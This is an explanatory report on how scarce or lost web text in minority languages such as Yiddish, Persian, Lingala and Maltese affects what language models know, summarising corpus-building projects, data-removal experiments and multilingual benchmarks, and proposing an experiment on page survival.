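Common Crawl's Web Languages Project asks speakers to list websites in their languages, which helps with sites that few others link to. Between October 2024 and September 2025, 67 volunteers made 266 contributions, adding 4,700 non-English addresses. The published count is of addresses rather than of pages the crawler found through them, and Common Crawl's 2026 reports on its language work don't update these numbers.

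Volunteers' lists also need checking, and 42 languages were waiting for a reviewer, including Cornish and Walloon but also Japanese, Polish and Russian. The project can find only text that is already online, and the pages it finds still have to pass developers' filters.

Other groups build whole corpora instead of only collecting web addresses. Common Crawl describes Danish Dynaword, an openly licensed collection with contributions from companies, universities and public bodies. It has more than four times as many tokens as comparable Danish collections. Another group collected 30 billion words from Italian discussion boards because Italian makes up a small share of Common Crawl. Danish and Italian have many more websites and institutions than Dagbani or Greenlandic.

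The African Languages Lab has assembled 19 billion tokens of text and matching speech in 40 languages, an average of about 475 million tokens per language. It is the largest checked collection of its kind, according to Common Crawl. The collection reuses some translated text that others had already taken from Common Crawl. The lab argues that a shortage of data holds these languages back more than model size does.

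Commissioning new text is difficult as well as expensive. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, reports that researchers struggle to find proficient translators for languages with few resources. One remedy is to translate from a language other than English. A translator of K'iche', a Maya language of Guatemala, is more likely to know Spanish than English. *SMOL* (2025) commissioned professional translations into 115 under-represented languages. CommonLID, which annotators made from existing web text, has more than ten times as many lines as SMOL.

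### The Yiddish corpus

Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, give the fullest account of a collecting project for a minority language. About a million people speak Yiddish. The researchers first checked the Yiddish part of mC4, which has about 144,000 pages:

| Contents of mC4's Yiddish pages | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages from known Yiddish sources | 42.2 |
| Machine translation | 29.8 |
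| Hebrew labelled as Yiddish | 21.9 |
| Other | 6.2 |

They then built their own corpus of 915 million words. Books from the Yiddish Book Center, an American organisation that has digitised Yiddish literature, supplied 723 million words, or 79%. OCR software made for Yiddish had already turned more than 12,000 of the books into text. Two discussion forums supplied another 19%, and the Yiddish Wikipedia 0.3%.

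The researchers used the corpus to continue training Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, which took 207 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $620, far less than it must have cost to collect and scan the books. The Blavatnik Family Foundation and a European research network supported part of the work.

The Center licensed its books for research, and the researchers released the model for non-commercial use only. A company therefore can't build a product on it, though anyone can download the machine-translated Yiddish in mC4. The forum members had less say than the Center, because the researchers collected their public posts under fair use. The researchers then removed usernames and dates and shuffled the text to make posts hard to trace to their writers.

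Some Indigenous groups want more control than a licence gives. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that developers across the Inuit regions of Canada are building Inuktitut tools with their communities. They say the communities must keep ownership of the technology to guard against malicious uses of AI. Polar Journal describes a similar worry in Greenland, where a forged government letter appeared in 2019. Good translation software makes it easier for outsiders to write convincing disinformation in a small language. Withholding text lowers that risk, but general AI models then learn the language from whatever is already online.

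### Whether small collections do more than filtered web text

Katz and colleagues' model averaged 62.6 across 14 Yiddish tests, compared with 56.8 for the original Llama and 57.0 for the best of the other models they tried. Its lead was largest in translation from English to Yiddish. It also wrote more like a native speaker, using more of the language's Hebrew and Aramaic vocabulary. These words made up about 6.2% of the main words in reference translations, 4.7% in the new model's translations and 1.6% in Llama's. In mC4, the machine-translated pages used them about a third as often as the genuine pages, which fits the idea that Llama learned a less distinctive Yiddish from bad web text.

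But the Yiddish corpus has about three times as many words as the whole Yiddish part of mC4, and probably about seven times as many as the genuine part. The improvement could come from better text, more text, or simply extra training on Yiddish. To separate these causes, Katz and colleagues would have had to train one copy of Llama on the new corpus and another, for just as long, on mC4's Yiddish, but they did not run that comparison.

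Tatariya and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of text quality. They trained small models on the raw and the filtered Wikipedias of 50 languages and compared how well the models sorted texts by topic. Most scores hardly changed after filtering, so the removed text had added little. Random cuts of the same size lowered scores more on average. The Cebuano model improved by 12% after filtering removed most of the bot-written articles from its training data.

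Filtering had the opposite effect for Acehnese, an Indonesian language. Its Wikipedia had only about 13,000 articles, the filters removed 54% of them, and the score of a model trained from scratch fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead used the remaining articles to adapt a model that had already learned other languages, the score rose by 0.08. Clean text seems to be enough for a model that can build on other languages, while a model trained from scratch may need even poor text.

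Penedo and colleagues' comparisons suggest that expert attention matters too. Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages, but in some languages a dataset built for that language alone, often by native speakers, did better. Those datasets were not necessarily small, and many came from the same web, but their makers knew which pages to keep.

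The evidence is therefore stronger for having speakers choose and check the text than for keeping a collection small. For languages with a large printed literature, such as Yiddish, digitising books can add far more text than better filters could recover from the web. Many languages have no such literature, so new text has to come from people willing to write, translate or be recorded.

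## How missing text shows in what models know

Dead pages, closed platforms, selective crawlers and filters leave less text from some populations than from others. Models don't necessarily know less about those populations, because a lost page may repeat what surviving pages record. Researchers have looked for an effect by comparing accuracy with the amount of text on a subject, by retraining models after adding or removing text, and by auditing finished models across countries and languages. Only the second method can show that the text itself causes a difference in what models know.

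### Rare facts and poorer countries

Language models tend to answer factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents contain the relevant facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of training corpora for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

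To test for a causal link, the researchers trained a smaller model on C4, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had only a few, both versions did badly, so removing the documents made little difference. If only a handful of pages cover a community, losing them may not lower a model's score, because the model had not learned those facts to begin with.

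The same team compared five English collections, including C4 and Wikipedia. Questions with many relevant documents in one collection tended to have many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding a second English web corpus is therefore unlikely to supply a fact missing from the first.

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) summarises two later tests that found gaps between countries. On WorldBench (2024), which tests recall of public economic statistics, models had much higher error rates for poorer countries. On TiEBe (2025), which covers notable events taken from Wikipedia, models recalled American events far better than French or Brazilian ones. Wealth alone does not explain that result, since France is a rich country with a lot of text online.

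### What happens when researchers remove text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how removing facts from Persian training text affects what a model knows. They took a small model already trained on 187 billion tokens of English and trained it further on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, then repeated the Persian stage with particular facts removed. The test covered 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, and for each one the model had to rank the right answer above four similar wrong ones.

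| Persian training text | Persian text removed (%) | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 |
| Full corpus | 0 | 46.6 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5 | 32.4 |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.8 | 47.2 |

Removing every sentence about the subjects lowered the score by 14 points, about two-thirds of what the Persian text had added, while removing nearly as much text at random did not lower it. For these facts, it mattered whether sentences about them remained in the corpus, and an 8% change in the total amount of Persian made no visible difference.

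A second removal experiment found almost no loss, because other sites had copied the missing material. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. One model was trained on the full data. Another was trained only on sites whose robots.txt still allowed AI crawlers in January 2025, which excluded 8% of the tokens. A third also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed another 4%. Their average scores on ten general tests were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6, respectively.

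The researchers found long passages from New York Times articles in 0.354% of the corpus's documents before removing blocked sites and 0.267% afterward. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. On 1,000 questions written from Times articles, the model trained without blocked sites scored 27.5% and the model trained on the full corpus scored 28.9%, a gap small enough to be chance. Medical text was harder to replace. The team trained a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion tokens on another 100 billion. It scored 46.9% on questions about health and science claims when the extra text included pages from blocked medical sites, and 44.5% when it didn't.

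The fall in highly rated news in FineWeb since 2020 would therefore probably lower a model's scores on general tests only slightly. Fan and colleagues' result applies to text that others copy, such as Times articles. Nobody republishes most village websites or small forums, so a model trained without one has no second source for what it contained. General knowledge tests would not detect that loss because their questions don't cover such material.

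How much text a model needs to learn a fact also limits what preservation can achieve. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted invented texts into the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. Each text had to make up roughly 0.003% of the data before the model learned its facts reliably. In a run of 28 billion tokens, that share would be 840,000 tokens, or about 1,700 repetitions of a 500-token text. Larger models probably need less, since they recall rare facts better. Still, one rescued page is more likely to help a reader, or a model that looks it up, than a model that sees it once in training. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact consistently helped models learn it and removing them hindered it, but neither fully determined the outcome.

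### Well-linked and poorly linked sites

Common Crawl favors well-linked sites, which would matter less if the rest of the web held the same information. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether it does, using a method called WebGraphMix. They scored 13.9 million sites in a Common Crawl link map by betweenness, which measures how often a site lies on the shortest chain of links between two others. Wikipedia and YouTube score very high, while a dance-film company and a personal blog of creative writing are near the bottom. They then trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, changing only which sites the text came from.

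| Source of the training text | All 23 tests (%) | Science and factual knowledge (%) | Jeopardy trivia (%) | Wikidata facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8 | 34.2 | 15.3 | 58.9 |
| Well-linked sites | 39.4 | 33.9 | 10.1 | 59.6 |
| Poorly linked sites | 40.0 | 35.4 | 14.5 | 59.5 |
| Half of each | 41.4 | 35.4 | 13.0 | 60.2 |
| Pages a quality classifier prefers | 42.3 | 38.9 | 26.8 | 60.2 |
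| Half of each, with the classifier | 43.8 | 39.7 | 27.1 | 59.8 |

The even mix did best among the options that used only links, and it still helped when the team combined it with a quality classifier. Text from poorly linked sites led to better knowledge scores than text from well-linked ones. This was also true with Katz centrality, a second measure that gives more weight to links from influential sites.

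The evidence that poorly linked sites hold knowledge other sites lack is weaker than the headline result suggests. Logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, which require no factual knowledge, produced almost half of the science and knowledge group's 1.2-point gain over a random sample. On Jeopardy trivia, the purest test of recall, poorly linked sites beat well-linked ones by more than four points, but the random sample beat both of them and the even mix. The classifier raised the trivia score far more than any choice of sites did. In smaller models of 412 million parameters, text from poorly linked sites gave no gain in knowledge.

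None of the 23 tests covers information found only on a poorly linked site. A question about the dance-film company would have tested this directly. The experiment also leaves out every site that Common Crawl never found, and these probably have the fewest links.

Ostendorff found that a site's centrality varies with its main language, so a developer who changed the balance of well-linked and poorly linked sites in a multilingual corpus could also change the balance of languages.

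### Gaps between languages

Researchers have the most data on differences between languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models by having them translate English passages into 29 languages and back again, and a panel of AI judges compared the results with the originals. Models generally scored higher in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, which ranged from about 6% for German to 0.0001% for Fijian and Dzongkha. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share was 0.86, so each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly equal gain in quality. The penalty for languages with little text is shrinking with each new generation of models.

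A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text it has. Thai has about 13 times as many speakers as Finnish, but each makes up 0.37% of the crawl. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but very little text, because much of the Philippine web is in English.

Questions translated from English test command of a language but leave out what its speakers know. *Global PIQA* (2025) comes closer to testing that knowledge. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote 100 two-choice questions about everyday life in each of 136 languages and varieties, and about 60% of the questions involve local food, customs or sayings. The team also translated 103 culturally neutral, four-choice questions into 131 languages and varieties. The tested models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

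Some of these models averaged more than 90% on both sets. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the downloadable models, scored 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% on those in sub-Saharan African languages. The table gives the best score by any model in each of six African languages.

| Language | Translated neutral questions (%) | Locally written questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 |
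| Lingala | 92 | 72 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 |
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 |

A model that guessed would get 25% of the translated questions and 50% of the local ones, so the columns need a correction before comparison:

score above guessing = (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

In Ekpeye, spoken in Nigeria, the best model hardly understands the neutral questions. In Lingala and Malagasy, models handle the language well but do much worse on questions about daily life where people speak it. The Lingala scores are 89% on neutral questions and 44% on local ones. One would expect this gap if a model had learned a language mainly from translated or general text. However, the local sets differ in difficulty, and with 100 questions a score of 72% could be off by about nine points either way.

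Audits of other kinds of knowledge find similar gaps but reveal little about the cause. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list the coauthors of academic papers. The models did this far more often for highly cited authors, and the results varied considerably between regions.

### What can replace missing text

The best case for optimism comes from commercial models. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. In one game, a player describes a word without using any word on a forbidden list, and in another, two players negotiate over a set of items. Scores run from 0 to 100.

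| Model | English | Maltese | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2 (downloadable) | 65.6 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 (downloadable) | 54.6 | 12.3 | 19.3 |

Among the EU languages, all seven downloadable models did worst in Irish or Maltese, which have very little text online. Claude Opus 4.8's weakest EU language was Spanish, which has more text than most. The two commercial models led in every language tested, even though some have about a ten-thousandth as much public web text as others. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal quality across languages is possible but that public crawls alone won't produce it. The companies do not disclose what made the difference, which could be private crawls, paid writers, synthetic text or larger models. An OpenAI model translated the games' prompts, which may have favored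 GPT-5.4, and native speakers checked the translations in only six languages, which did not include Irish or Maltese.

These games test how well a model uses a language. A model could play them perfectly in Maltese without knowing anything about Malta that English sources leave out.

**Transfer between languages.** A model that learns a fact in English can sometimes state it in another language. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much one language's text helps with another, using 774 training runs. They expressed the result as a formula for the effective amount of text a model has in a language:

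effective text = own text + (τ₁ × text in related language 1) + (τ₂ × text in related language 2) + … + (τ_other × all remaining text)

Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. If τ were 0.05 for English (an invented figure), 100 billion English tokens would help a small language as much as 5 billion of its own. In tests with pairs of languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Sharing a script helped most, followed by belonging to the same language family. Urdu and Pashto did not gain from any partner. Adding more languages reduced quality somewhat for each one, though less in larger models.

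The formula predicts how well a model anticipates the next word, not which facts it knows. Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment shows why that difference matters. They removed every Persian sentence about the subjects. Among facts the model got right in English, it also got 41.5% of the globally known ones right in Persian, but only 25.0% of those about Iran and the Persian-speaking world. With no Persian text at all, the scores were 27.4% and 29.2%, which amounts to guessing with some help from names.

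This is because the English corpus mentioned globally known subjects a median of 196,000 times but Persian subjects only 284 times. Both groups were common in the Persian corpus, with medians of about 35,000 for global subjects and 40,000 for Persian ones. English text had little information about Persian subjects to transfer, so transfer supplies general knowledge but is weakest for the knowledge a local web would have supplied. Transfer may work better with larger models and closer languages, since this model had only 572 million parameters and English and Persian use different scripts.

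*The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports a compatible result for finished models. After removing the effect of how well a model handles each language, it found that asking in the local language gave better access to local knowledge in 98% of the combinations tested. Models developed in a region had a larger advantage in its language, which the paper attributes more to targeted regional training than to corpus size.

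**Translated and synthetic text.** Developers can translate English text into a small language or have a model write new text in it. Training on this text can teach a model vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge, but the quality is worst in the languages that need it most. For *Global PIQA*, software translated the neutral questions and native speakers corrected them, changing an average of 25 characters per question across all languages and 274 in Ekpeye. Sixteen of the 146 groups that wrote local questions had AI models draft some. Two of those groups reported keeping 15% and 22% of the drafts. A group working in Tamil found the drafts "consistently inadequate".

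A developer can also repeat the little real text there is. In *ATLAS*, U tokens of unique text that a model reads several times, for a total of D tokens, are worth

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ]

where λ sets how fast the benefit fades. With λ at 0.5 (again invented), ten readings are worth about three times one reading, and no number of readings is worth more than that. Repetition can improve a model's grip on a text. It cannot add a fact that the text leaves out.

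Models can now search the web while answering, so they don't need to have learned every fact in training. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents greatly reduced its dependence on training text, although search worked somewhat better for well-documented facts. Search works well for local and recent knowledge, and a single surviving page can be enough to answer a question.

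Web search fails when the page is gone. A page that survives only in a web archive is hard to find without its old address, and a page that nobody copied can't be retrieved. Models also understand some languages less well than others. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same passage in English and in other languages and asked questions about it. Across 16 languages, answers based on the non-English versions scored an average of 0.077 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap was larger for languages with fewer digital resources. So even when a search finds a Lingala page, a model may answer less well from it than from the same page in English.

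### Why preservation is hard to isolate

No study has linked the rate at which a population's pages survive to how accurate models are about that population. The few available archiving rates by language do not obviously match model performance. Web archives held a smaller share of Danish pages than of Arabic ones, yet the nine models in the dialogue games averaged 58.6 in Danish and 49.3 in Arabic. Denmark's closed national archive accounts for some of that mismatch, and the games do not test knowledge, but the comparison still shows that a raw correlation would prove little.

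Several causes are correlated. People in richer countries write more online, can afford to keep sites running, and attract more links and more archivists. Developers also put more work into their languages. Korean and Arabic have less text in Common Crawl than Czech or Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues treat them as high-resource because the leading companies invest in them directly.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' estimates of public opinion with survey results around the world. Errors were smaller in countries with more internet users and in countries with higher income per person. Depending on the model, internet use explained 8% to 24% of the variation in errors, and income explained 11% to 27%. The two measures overlap so much that the comparison can't separate them, and either could be a proxy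 for how much of a country's text survives.

Even a perfect measure of surviving text would not show whether a community's missing text was lost or never written. In an invented example, one community wrote 10 million pages and lost half of them, while another wrote 5 million and lost none. Both now have 5 million pages, so they count the same in a correlation between surviving text and model accuracy. Better archiving could have doubled the first community's surviving text but could not have added to the second's, which would have grown only if more people had written.

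### An experiment that would separate the causes

Old crawls make a direct test possible, because they still contain pages that have since gone offline. Researchers could compare each community with itself, which would hold its wealth, internet access and number of speakers constant:

1. Collect several communities' pages from old crawls and request each address again to find out which pages have disappeared.
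2. Have members of each community write questions about facts on the vanished pages, and count how many other documents in the corpus state the same fact.
3. Train one model on all the pages, a second without the vanished pages, and a third without an equal amount of surviving text from the same community, matched for length, type of site and quality score.
4. Train each version several times from different random starts, and compare their answers to the questions.

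If the second model did worse than the first while the third did not, the loss of those particular pages would be the cause. The count from step 2 would show whether the damage is limited to facts that nobody else recorded. The researchers could then estimate how much of a gap between two communities comes from differences in page survival. They would delete pages from the better-preserved community until both had lost the same share, and measure how much of the gap closed.

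The training would be affordable. Badoni and colleagues' larger models each took about 90 hours on four Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $1,080 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Five runs of each of three versions would cost around $16,000. The questions would cost more. To detect a fall in accuracy from 40% to 35% at the usual thresholds for significance and power, each community would need about 1,500 questions if two separate groups of questions were compared, and fewer if both models answered the same ones. *Global PIQA* has 100 per language, and the Persian study had 114 about Persian subjects.

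Model size would be a problem too. Kandpal and colleagues saw that small models learn rare facts so badly that deleting the only page about something might change nothing. The researchers would need either much larger models or a test in which the model can search the corpus as it answers.

The experiment would also miss pages that no open crawl ever copied, but a national web archive could include them. Denmark's library, for example, could train one Danish model on its pages that Common Crawl also has, and another on those plus the pages that only the library has, without any text leaving the building.
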